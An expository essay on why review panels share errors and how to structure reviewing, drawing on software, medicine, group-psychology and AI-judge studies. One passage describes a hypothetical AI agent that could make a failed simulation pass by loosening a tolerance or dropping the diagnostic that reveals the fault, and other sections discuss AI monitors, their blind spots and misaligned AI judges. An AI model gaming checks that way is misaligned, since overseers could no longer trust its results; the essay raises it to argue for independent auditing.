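Knight and Leveson left their programmers free to choose an approach and hoped that chance would make the programs different. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if the teams have to use different methods. An input then has two difficulties, *t*_A for method A and *t*_B for method B. One program of each kind will both fail with probability

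*p*_A × *p*_B + covariance of *t*_A and *t*_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods. If inputs that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

For example, suppose half of the chemical company's bad proposals involve reactions and the other half involve moving parts. A chemist misses 5% of the first kind and 24% of the second, while a mechanical engineer does the reverse. Each misses 14.5% overall, as before. Two chemists would both miss 3.0% of bad proposals, two independent reviewers would both miss 2.1%, and the chemist and the engineer would both miss 1.2%.

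*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same theory to people who look for mistakes, which is closer to what a review panel does. It used an experiment in which students searched two simulated railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. The data covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested its behaviour. On average, the code readers missed 42.6% of the faults and the testers missed 48.3%. Littlewood and colleagues used the share of each group that missed each fault to estimate how often two people would both miss it.

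| Pair | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 18.1% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 23.3% | 30.6% |
| One of each | 20.6% | 18.9% |

A checker and a tester together miss over a fifth fewer faults than two checkers do, even though testers were individually weaker. Someone who assumed independence would choose the two checkers. The advantage of mixing them grows with the size of the panel. The same data imply that four checkers would all miss 11.4% of the faults, compared with 4.7% for two checkers and two testers.

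The reason is that testers and checkers tended to miss different faults. One fault was missed by 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers, and another by 81% of checkers but only 28% of testers. Checkers missed 70% of the faults in code that dealt with sections of a train's route, compared with 29% for testers, but they did better than testers on the rest.

These are estimates, since nobody actually worked in pairs, and 16 planted faults are a small sample. The covariance was clearly negative in one program and slightly positive in the other, although a mixed pair was the best choice in both.

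A mixed pair cannot do worse than the average of the two uniform pairs, because the average of (*t*_A − *t*_B)² is never negative, so the average of *t*_A × *t*_B is at most halfway between the averages of *t*_A² and *t*_B². But it can do worse than the better uniform pair. If checkers had a 20% chance of missing any given fault and testers had an 80% chance, two checkers would both miss it 4% of the time and a mixed pair 16% of the time. If the available methods seem equally good, alone and in combination, Littlewood and colleagues recommend spreading the work as evenly as possible, so five reviews by three methods would be split two, two and one rather than three, one and one.

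### What an added reviewer can tell apart

A reviewer can object to a dangerous proposal only if the reviewer can tell it from a safe one. Mahran (2026) builds a theory of AI monitoring on this point in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Each monitor sorts all possible cases into groups and cannot distinguish the cases within a group. A set of monitors can tell two cases apart if at least one of its members can. So adding a monitor helps the set distinguish more cases only if the new monitor can tell apart two cases that no existing monitor can.

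In Mahran's example, monitors examine worked solutions to a problem. The answer is a digit from 0 to 9 and the reasoning is either valid or flawed, so there are 20 possible cases. A monitor that reads only the answer sorts them into ten groups. A second monitor that reads only the answer adds nothing, however carefully it reads. A monitor that checks only whether the reasoning is valid sorts the cases into just two groups, but together with the first it can distinguish all 20.

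The theory assumes that a monitor always gives the same response to the same input, so it either always separates two cases or never does. Real reviewers are less consistent. A tired engineer may notice corrosion on Monday and overlook it on Friday, and a second engineer with the same skills might then catch it. Mahran acknowledges that averaging votes from repeated judgements, which the theory does not model, may still help. The criterion therefore applies best to a blind spot, where every current reviewer fails every time.

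A reviewer can also pass the test without being useful. A single pair of cases is enough to pass, and the two cases may differ only in something irrelevant, such as the proposal's typeface. Even if the difference matters, the reviewer may notice it and draw the wrong conclusion.

Reviewers can also miss an error when none of them has all the relevant information. Suppose a seal withstands high pressure and high temperature but not both at once. If one reviewer sees only the pressures and another only the temperatures, neither has a reason to object to a design that exposes the seal to both, so it passes even though either could veto it. Together they have enough information to identify the dangerous designs, but someone has to combine it.

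### Physicians and language models

People and AI models learn very differently, so a panel of both might have fewer shared flaws. The largest test so far comes from medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 2,133 written case descriptions and 40,762 physician responses, each listing one or more possible diagnoses. They asked five language models for their five most likely diagnoses in each case. They then combined the physicians' and models' lists into one ranking, giving more weight to diagnoses near the top of a list and to sources that had been more accurate on a separate part of the data.

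Groups that mixed physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding the best or second-best model to a group of physicians improved its diagnoses more than adding another physician. Part of the reason is that four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but that does not explain why adding physicians also improved the models' combined answers.

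The best model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% of those. So *c* in the selection rule is 0.30, and both miss the diagnosis in about 24% of all cases. The weakest model missed it in 54% of cases, and a physician caught 38% of those, so both missed it in about 34% of all cases. These figures apply only if someone reads both lists in full. A combined list of five diagnoses may drop a correct one, so adding one physician to the best model can raise its accuracy on this measure by at most ten percentage points.

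Physicians and models made different errors, but their errors were not independent. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases but in only 30% of the cases that the best model missed. Physicians and the best model both missed 24% of cases, compared with the 17% expected if their errors had been independent. The error correlation is about 0.3, probably in part because some cases are hard for everyone. The summary in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* is therefore somewhat too strong when it says that humans and AI make systematically different errors that cancel each other out.

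All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. Current models presumably miss fewer diagnoses, but it is unclear whether physicians would catch a larger or smaller share of the ones these models still miss.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), found that a team picked at random from a varied pool can do better than a team of the pool's best performers. In a large pool, the best performers tend to be alike and get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page's simulated agents search many points on a circle for the highest value, each using its own fixed set of step lengths. When one agent can't find a higher value, the next continues from the same point, and the team stops when every agent is stuck.

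Hong and Page also offered a mathematical theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calling their arguments "fundamentally flawed". She mainly objects that the theorem's assumptions already contain its conclusion. The theorem assumes that no agent always finds the best answer alone, but that some agent in the pool can improve on any answer except the best. A large enough random team will include all of these agents, so it never gets stuck. The pool also contains many copies of each agent, so the team of top performers consists of copies of the single best agent, which all get stuck at the same answers.

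For a review panel, the assumption that every wrong answer can be improved by someone in the pool means that the pool has no blind spot. The company can't take this for granted, because it needs to find out whether the pool has one. If none of the candidates knows about vibration, a random selection of them won't either.

The simulations do not rely on the theorem, but their results depend on the kind of problem. Hong and Page gave each point on the circle a random value, so an agent that does well on one problem has no skill that would carry over to the next. When neighbouring points have similar values, as similar designs often do, teams of the best performers can outperform more diverse teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence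 of when it does. The company can avoid having to settle that question by measuring how many of its panel's misses each candidate catches.

### What to vary and what it may cost

Until the company has such measurements, it has to guess which differences between reviewers will matter. The best basis for that guess is the suspected cause of the shared flaw.

If the reviewers all depend on one inspection report, the company should pay for a second inspection. If each inspection makes 5% of bad proposals look safe and the inspectors err independently, both reports will be wrong about only 0.25% of bad proposals. However, well-hidden corrosion may well mislead both inspectors. Dividing the existing file among the reviewers would be cheaper, but it gives each reviewer less information and risks the problem of the seal.

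Using different methods can help even when reviewers have the same evidence. One reviewer might calculate the stresses in a pipe, another might run a simulation, and a third might search the records of past accidents for similar designs. Some of these methods will be worse than the one the company would otherwise have had every reviewer use. Among the railway students, the weaker method lowered individual accuracy by about six percentage points, but the mixed pair more than made up for the loss.

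Differences in training are harder to judge from outside. A panel that overlooks vibration would naturally recruit a vibration specialist, who may know little about chemistry and object to processes that any chemist would recognise as safe. More experience in the same field does not substitute for different training. Knight and Leveson's most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with the others.

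Reviewers may also err together because they all gain from approval. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the job to finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that reveals the fault. A reviewer with the same goal would have the same reason to accept the shortcut. DeBardeleben therefore recommends that the process proposing an action not be its only approver and auditor. At the chemical company, at least one reviewer should have no stake in production targets. Paying that reviewer for each objection would reward mistaken objections as well as valid ones.

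A difference in name or origin is weak evidence that two reviewers fail in different places. Language models from different developers still share many of their errors, and the students in Virginia and California made the same mistakes 3,000 miles apart. In another experiment with N-version programming, the programmers worked from three specifications, each in a different language. One person had written all three, so Knight and Leveson called the specifications' independence "syntactic only". If two AI reviewers from rival companies both approve the 50 proposals in the blind spot, the second reviewer adds no protection on those proposals.

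## Whether reviewers should confer before they vote

Conferring before a vote spreads information, but it also makes reviewers' judgements more alike. If one reviewer has seen only the pressures on a seal and another only the temperatures, a short conversation would probably reveal a danger that neither could see alone. The same conversation might also reveal that the chief engineer likes the design, and some reviewers would then approve it for that reason. Conferring helps when somebody on the panel has the missing information and the others can recognise it as right once they hear it. If either condition fails, the reviewers may do little more than copy each other.

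Suppose the chemical company's five reviewers form their opinions alone and then talk until they agree. At best, any reviewer who sees a real danger convinces the rest. The panel misses a bad proposal only if all five missed it on their own, so a majority check has the same miss rate as a veto. If the reviewers are equally good at seeing through mistaken objections, the majority check also avoids most of the veto's false blocks. At worst, whoever is in the minority gives in. The majority check reaches the same verdicts as before, but the veto now misses as many bad proposals as the majority check, because a lone objector withdraws the objection. The table gives the share of bad proposals missed by the panel with a 5% blind spot and by the graded panel, which reviews proposals with dangers ranging from obvious to nearly undetectable.

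| Discussion | Majority check, blind spot | Majority check, graded | Veto, blind spot | Veto, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 10.2% | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| A correct objection convinces everyone | 5.0% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| The minority gives in | 5.8% | 10.2% | 5.8% | 10.2% |

Under a veto, one objection is enough to stop a proposal, so persuading other reviewers to share it stops no further proposals. Discussion can reduce the number of flawed proposals the veto misses only by producing an objection that nobody had before, as with the seal. Its other benefit is that colleagues may talk a reviewer out of a mistaken objection.

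Real discussions fall somewhere between these extremes. In the graded panel, three or four reviewers miss the danger in 8.7% of bad proposals, and a correct minority could persuade them to change the verdict. In another 26.6%, one or two reviewers miss it and could persuade the correct majority to do the same. Discussion therefore lowers the majority check's miss rate only if correct minorities prevail more than about three times as often as mistaken ones (26.6 divided by 8.7). In the blind-spot panel the two shares are 0.8% and 38.1%, so correct minorities would have to prevail 47 times as often. That panel has little to gain from conferring because its majority is seldom wrong when its reviewers disagree.

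Even mild deference makes a group miss many more bad proposals. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, analyses voters who each adopt an opinion leader's view with probability π and otherwise rely on their own judgement. If the leader is as accurate as the voters and their private judgements are independent, any two votes have a correlation of π². If the company's reviewers, whose errors would otherwise be independent, follow the chief engineer half the time, the correlation is 0.25. The majority check then misses 9.5% of bad proposals instead of 2.4%, and the veto misses 0.9% instead of 0.006%, although each reviewer still misses 14.5%.

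### Seeing other people's answers

The best-known evidence against conferring comes from *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), an experiment in which participants were not allowed to talk. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average answer, everyone's individual answers or nothing, depending on the question.

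When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged and they became more confident, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers. Counting outward from the middle, it typically took one more answer on each side to enclose the truth than in groups that had not seen others' answers.

A simple identity helps to interpret this result:

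squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − diversity

Here diversity is the variance of the answers around their average. If diversity falls and the error on the left stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. For example, the five engineers who relied on a faulty table estimated a pipe's life at 16, 13, 15, 11 and 15 years, when its true life was ten. Their average is 14, which has a squared error of 16. If each engineer now moves halfway towards 14, the individuals' average squared error drops from 19.2 to 16.8. Three engineers have moved closer to the truth, and the two who had said 13 and 11 have moved further away. The panel's average is as wrong as before, but the answers look more trustworthy because they are closer together.

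This largely explains an apparent conflict with *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014), which concluded that discussion helps. In that study, students answered 16 questions, discussed each one for 90 seconds by online chat in groups of eight to ten, and then answered again in private. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, whereas students who worked alone did not improve on any. Gürçay and colleagues also found a benefit when they reanalysed the Zurich data with their own methods.

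However, these tests compared the errors of individuals, whereas Lorenz and colleagues measured the error of the group's average. Gürçay and colleagues reproduced most of the improvement with a formula that moves each person's estimate towards the group's median, and moves it further the less confident the person is. This shift helps someone who will act on one engineer's estimate, but a company that averages the first estimates already gets most of the benefit without discussion.

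The chat did seem to let better-informed people stick to their answers. On 12 of the 16 questions, the students with the best first answers changed them less than the others did, and on all 16 the students with the worst answers changed them more. Unlike the Zurich students, the students who chatted did not become consistently more confident. Whether conferring improves a group's answer may depend on who has influence and how the first answers are spread. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that neither factor alone is enough to predict whether the crowd will improve.

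### Facts that only one reviewer knows

Reviewers who talk can exchange facts as well as opinions, but they often don't. Suppose seven facts count against a proposal and four count in its favour, all equally important. Three reviewers all know the four favourable facts and the same unfavourable one, and each knows two more unfavourable facts that the others don't. Each reviewer therefore counts four facts for the proposal and three against, although together they know all seven against. They would approve it unanimously if they voted without discussion, but a complete exchange of facts would reverse the verdict. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

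*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether group members would share information that only some of them had. Students in groups of four chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each, while all three had four bad points. In some groups, every student read all of these points. In others, each student saw all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and all four of a rival's good points but only one of the bad ones. Together, the four students still had every fact about every candidate.

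The groups with divided information tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support at the start. Members' recall afterwards indicated that discussion had preserved their distorted picture of the candidates. Stasser and Titus suggest that people argue for the candidate they already prefer, and that a fact many people know has more chances to come up. If everyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all five reviewers has an 83% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one.

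A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that shared more of their privately held facts did better. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same in groups of three working out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everybody knew, but only how much privately held information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

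These results do not support voting in silence, though they are sometimes taken to. The comparison is with groups that had all the facts from the start, and reviewers who never talk don't have all the facts either. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in *Process gains in group decision making* that groups did better on hidden profiles than their members had before the discussion, although they did not always find the answer even when the usual faults of group discussion were absent. The company should therefore not rely on conversation to share the facts. It could give every reviewer the whole file or, where that is too long, have each reviewer list the facts behind their verdict.

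The question a group is asked may also matter. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* proposes that groups overlook less of their members' private information if they believe the task has a provably correct answer. A panel asked whether a seal will fail might therefore overlook less of what its members know than one asked whether the design seems acceptable.

### Answers that others can recognise

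The second condition for discussion to work is that a correct argument convinces people who did not think of it. Peter Wason's selection task is a good example. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People must pick the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many pick E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. People rarely find this answer alone, but the explanation is short and hard to dispute.

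In a study published in 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. If five people each have a 9% chance of being right and vote without talking, the majority will be right less than 1% of the time. Five such people would include at least one solver only about 38% of the time, so the groups also did better than we would expect if they had merely adopted the answer of a member who already knew it. The 9% is a rough figure because so few individuals took part, but the difference between voting and talking is far too large to be explained by that imprecision.

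Most review problems are harder to settle than a card puzzle. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) reports an experiment in which people looked for the rule behind a set of examples. Groups of four did as well as the second-best of four people working alone at recognising correct hypotheses, and as well as the best of the four at rejecting implausible ones. The second result is encouraging for reviewers, whose main job is to reject errors. The results also suggest that a person who is right will sometimes need support from someone else in the group.

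Dietrich and Spiekermann's jury theorem holds fixed everything that influences the voters, including discussion, which they argue can turn difficult problems into easier ones. In the notation used here, making a problem easier lowers *t*, the probability that a reviewer misses the danger in a particular proposal. Lowering *t* from 0.7 to 0.3 would reduce a five-member majority's miss rate on that proposal from 84% to 16%. They add that discussion need not make votes more alike overall, because it may weaken other common influences. On their account, discussion doesn't violate a premise of the theorem, but a discussion that spreads a wrong theory raises *t*. The selection task shows that large improvements are possible when reviewers can check an argument for themselves, but there is much less reason to expect them when reviewers can only weigh one person's confidence against another's.

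### AI reviewers that talk to each other

Panels of small AI models have gained little from discussion so far. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as judges of whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems were correct. The best single judge was right on 89.55% of 64,824 cases. The researchers then formed all ten possible three-member juries from the five best judges and had them vote without discussion. The best jury scored 89.61%, a lead of 0.06 percentage points, which is smaller than the statistical uncertainty in either figure.

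In the debates, three judges gave independent verdicts and then criticised each other's reasoning for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. No debate did better than its strongest member working alone. The best debate, among three copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 87.04%, while a single copy scored 87.81%. The best debate among different models scored 3.29 points lower than its strongest member.

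A mixed panel may fall short of its best member because the other two are weaker, whether or not they talk. But the copies of one model were about equally able, so debate itself probably did some harm in that panel. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident wrong verdict can spread to a judge that had been right. The result is rather discouraging because the judges also had a reference answer, which a judge that was right could have cited. However, the experiment covered only one debate procedure and only right-or-wrong verdicts, and judges that share most of their mistakes have few that talking could correct.

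Models can also move towards a false belief that few of them held at first. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters changed their stated confidence in a claim after reading another agent's confidence in it. The claims included popular falsehoods, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. Classical theories of consensus treat a person's new opinion as a weighted average of their own opinion and those they have heard, so it always falls within the range of those opinions. But depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of the updates fell outside the range of the two opinions.

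A small upward drift in each exchange adds up over many. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, populations of four of the eight models came to believe the false claims. Dhayalkar also ran real groups of twelve agents for eight rounds. On two false claims, groups of one 7-billion-parameter model ended with an average confidence of 0.73, while groups of an 8-billion-parameter model ended at 0.14. Model size therefore did not determine the outcome, and how the agents were connected made little difference, but rewording their messages could change a population's final confidence.

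In the simulations, adding agents that never gave up the truth, up to 10% of the population, moved the population's average confidence by at most 0.15 but often prevented agreement. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero. Such agents would usually lose under a majority check, but with a veto they would stop the proposal, provided the procedure does not require everyone to agree before voting.

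The agents in this study shared how confident they were but no evidence, so the study resembles the Zurich experiment more than a discussion of reasons. Both AI studies also used models far smaller than today's strongest models, which may recognise good arguments better and drift less. Anyone who plans to let AI reviewers confer can check this by having pairs of them discuss claims known to be false.

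### Sealed votes, Delphi and the devil's advocate

The simplest protection against copying is a sealed first vote, in which all reviewers write down their verdicts and reasons before hearing anyone else's. It takes little effort, preserves a lone objection, and gives the company the independent records it needs to measure how correlated the reviewers' errors are. But if one reviewer knows the seal's pressures and another knows its temperatures, a sealed vote alone doesn't bring those facts together.

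The Delphi method adds an exchange of information. As Gürçay and colleagues describe it, the members first judge independently, and a moderator then circulates their judgements and reasons without names. Members may revise their answers, and the process repeats until they agree. Anonymity should reduce the influence of the chief engineer's rank, although a distinctive argument or a very confident answer may reveal who wrote it. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment in which groups that exchanged reasons as well as figures were more accurate than groups that exchanged figures alone. For a safety panel, the method's weak point is that rounds continue until the members agree, which puts pressure on the one person who has noticed a problem. The company would do better to fix the number of rounds in advance.

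Some groups instead appoint a devil's advocate, who has to argue against the favoured option. In a hidden-profile experiment, *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion but had more personal conflict, which might make a decision harder to carry out. According to the paper, the benefit may shrink when the hidden information is harder to uncover. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated more and better ideas in a group than one who only played the part. An assigned critic may also be less persuasive than a sincere one, who usually has a reason for disagreeing and can answer follow-up questions about it. The assigned critic may run out of arguments, and the others may discount what the critic says because they know it is a role.

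All of these procedures do much less when every member holds the same false premise. The company's engineers all learned to disregard vibration, so a sealed vote would produce five approvals that look independent. Delphi rounds would circulate five sets of reasons that all omit vibration, and would probably make everyone more confident. If the reviewers were estimating a number, their answers would also move closer together around the wrong value, as *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes for crowds with a common bias.

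A devil's advocate has a somewhat better chance, because the role permits questions that nobody sincerely wants to ask. The advocate might ask why the calculation leaves out vibration and discover that nobody has a measurement to justify the omission. However, an advocate who learned from the same textbook as the others may never think of that question and may spend the meeting attacking the choice of valve. Sincere dissent would be more reliable, but by assumption nobody on the panel disagrees. To get it, the company would have to bring in someone with different training or obtain new evidence, and then make sure the panel doesn't drop the resulting objection during discussion.

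### An order of steps

For the chemical company, a reasonable procedure would combine the sealed vote with a structured exchange.

1. Each reviewer studies the proposal alone and records a verdict, the reasons for it and any numerical estimates. Nobody sees these until all five are in.
2. Each reviewer also lists the facts and assumptions behind the verdict. A coordinator without a vote combines the lists, removes the names and marks every item that only one person has mentioned.
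3. One reviewer, a different one each time, takes the combined list of assumptions and asks what evidence supports each. If the only support is that everyone believes it, the coordinator asks for a measurement or an outside opinion.
4. The panel discusses the marked facts and the objections before anyone argues for a verdict, and the chief engineer speaks last. Where a calculation or an inspection could settle an objection, the company orders it instead of prolonging the debate.
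5. The reviewers vote again in secret after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not they agree. Under a veto, an objection from the first vote stands unless the objector withdraws it and records what changed their mind.
6. The company keeps both votes and both sets of estimates. It uses the spread of the first estimates as a guide to uncertainty, because discussion will have narrowed the second.
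7. Once the outcomes of enough proposals are known, the company counts how often the second vote corrected a wrong verdict and how often it overturned a right one, separately for bad and sound proposals. If the harm from new errors exceeds the harm avoided, the company goes back to using the first vote and limits the exchange to facts that reviewers receive before they form an opinion.

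## Testing a panel that agrees

Five approvals may mean that the reviewers are all right or that they have all overlooked the same danger. The chemical company can't tell which from the votes alone. It needs other evidence, such as a measurement, an outcome, or a test case whose answer it already knows.

### What votes reveal without an answer key

Disagreement between reviewers reveals more about their error rates than agreement does. If two reviewers disagree on 20% of proposals, one of them is wrong about each of those, so at least one reviewer must be wrong about at least 10% of all proposals. If they agree on everything, their shared error rate could be anything from zero to 100%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds on this asymmetry by computing every combination of right and wrong answers consistent with the observed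 votes. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) applies the idea to AI judges. It describes an alarm that goes off when the judges' disagreements prove that at least one has fallen below a required accuracy, even if nobody knows the right answers. But two judges with the same flaw would never set it off, because they would agree.

Other methods get more information from the votes by making stronger assumptions. The Dawid–Skene method starts by treating the majority's verdicts as correct and uses them to estimate how often each reviewer wrongly approves or wrongly rejects a proposal. It then weights the votes by those error rates, revises the verdicts, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Like Condorcet's theorem, it assumes that reviewers err independently, given the truth about a proposal.

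The blind-spot panel, with its 5% blind spot and 10% miss rate elsewhere, breaks that assumption. Suppose each reviewer also objects by mistake to 10% of the proposals that look safe, including those in the blind spot. Votes on blind-spot proposals then follow the same pattern as votes on sound ones. The Dawid–Skene method would classify them as sound and estimate that a majority of five misses 0.9% of bad proposals, when the true figure is 5.8%. More votes would not expose the mistake, because the wrong explanation fits them perfectly. More elaborate methods allow for correlated votes, but they still require a way to distinguish agreement due to the truth from agreement due to something else the reviewers have in common.

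Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about language models in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They argue that when errors are correlated, no rule that uses only agreement, stated confidence or predicted popularity can reliably tell a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one. They also showed that models can agree when there is no right answer. They gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D after each. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35.

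Agreement is weaker evidence when reviewers can easily arrive at the same wrong answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and solutions were accepted based on agreement among different models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this worked as well as choosing with the answer key. Wrong answers to such problems can be spread over hundreds of numbers, but when a panel can only approve or object, all the reviewers who are wrong give the same answer.

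Agreement among copies of one model can be very weak evidence that their answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which 53 people each drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which are now old. On graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the tests. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly below the model's 52% error rate across all its science questions. A smaller model gave less consistent answers and was slightly more accurate.

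### When unanimity becomes suspicious

Adding reviewers who all approve can even make a proposal more likely to be bad. Suppose that half of the company's proposals are bad, that each reviewer independently approves 90% of sound ones, and that nobody ever objects to a proposal in the blind spot. If all *n* reviewers approve, the probability that the proposal is bad is

(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.9ⁿ)

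The numerator is the chance that a bad proposal gets *n* approvals, and 0.9ⁿ is the chance that a sound one does. The second column of the table gives the result, and each of the other two columns gives the result with one assumption changed.

| Reviewers, all approving | Basic case | Correlated objections to sound proposals | Mistaken objections also in the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.5% |
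| 3 | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 29.1% | 8.3% | 4.8% |

In the basic case, the first three reviewers catch nearly all the dangers outside the blind spot. Each further reviewer catches almost nothing new but still mistakenly objects to a tenth of the sound proposals that earlier reviewers approved. Five reviewers unanimously approve 59% of sound proposals and twenty approve only 12%, while both panels approve 5% of bad ones. Bad proposals therefore make up a larger share of the approvals from the panel of twenty.

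One objection can therefore be reassuring. If four of the five reviewers approve and one objects, the probability that the proposal is bad is only 0.13%. In this model, reviewers object only to proposals outside the blind spot, where four reviewers would rarely all miss a danger. The company could not get the same reassurance by asking somebody to object whatever the proposal, because a guaranteed objection would provide no information.

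The effect is much weaker if reviewers tend to object mistakenly to the same sound proposals, because they then still often approve sound proposals unanimously. With a correlation of 0.30 between objections, twenty reviewers unanimously approve 55% of sound proposals, and the probability that an approved proposal is bad rises only to 8.3%.

The last column shows that the rise also depends on the questionable assumption that reviewers approve blind-spot proposals more readily than sound ones. If a dangerous proposal looks like an ordinary safe one, reviewers should make as many mistaken objections to it as to any other. Unanimity then never becomes suspicious, but it also never brings the probability below 4.8%. The assumption is more plausible when the shared flaw itself discourages objections, as when the chief engineer has already praised the design or an inspection report makes everything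 look perfect.

The graded panel, whose proposals range from obvious dangers to nearly undetectable ones, also doesn't show much of a rise. When reviewers object independently, a proposal that five of them approve has a 2.4% chance of being bad. With twenty reviewers, the chance falls to 1.0%, because a few of them usually notice even a well-hidden danger.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out the paradox for several other cases, including police line-ups. Experiments suggest that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and an innocent one about 13% of the time if witnesses who choose wrongly choose at random. Gunn and colleagues assumed that half of suspects are guilty and that 1% of line-ups are biased in a way that makes each witness pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. The probability of guilt then peaks after three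 unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues also found a rationale for an ancient Jewish rule. The Sanhedrin, a court that had 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted any defendant whom all the judges found guilty. They borrowed error rates from research on modern juries and assumed that judges in a biased trial vote to convict 95% of the time. In their model, if 1% of trials are biased, the probability of guilt is about 95% when 21 judges vote to convict, 79% when 22 do and 59% when all 23 do. They acknowledge that the exact figures are unlikely to be right, partly because the judges talked to each other.

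Unanimity is a warning only where honest reviewers would normally disagree. In *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), Derek Abbott, who co-wrote the paper, gives the example of witnesses whom the suspect had held hostage for a month, all of whom one would expect to recognise him. Similarly, if each of the company's reviewers approved 99% of sound proposals instead of 90%, the chance that a proposal with twenty approvals was bad would be 5.8%, not 29%. The company should therefore compare how often its panel is unanimous with how often it would expect unanimity from the reviewers' individual records.

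Real AI judges can be wrong when they all agree, but they don't show the paradox. Kohli's nine language models were right on only 90.9% of the 319 items on which they were unanimous. Unanimity was still a good sign, because the majority was right on just 63.1% of the items on which at least one model disagreed.

### Asking reviewers to predict each other

A panel can be more useful if its members also predict what the others will say. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predict. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes. The group therefore overestimates the share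 of yes votes, so "no" is more popular than predicted and the method correctly selects it.

The company could do the same with twenty engineers. Suppose 15 approve a design and predict that 95% of the group will approve, while five know about a vibration problem, object, and predict 80%. The average prediction is

0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 80% = 91.25%

but only 75% actually approve. The objection is surprisingly popular and overrides the majority.

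Prelec and colleagues justify the rule with two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people say yes if Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90% say yes if it is. People know these percentages but not which world they are in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. In the actual world 60% vote yes, which is below the average prediction. For ideal respondents and a large enough group, the rule always selects the answer that the available evidence best supports. No rule based only on votes and confidence can do this, because two questions with opposite answers can produce the same votes and confidence.

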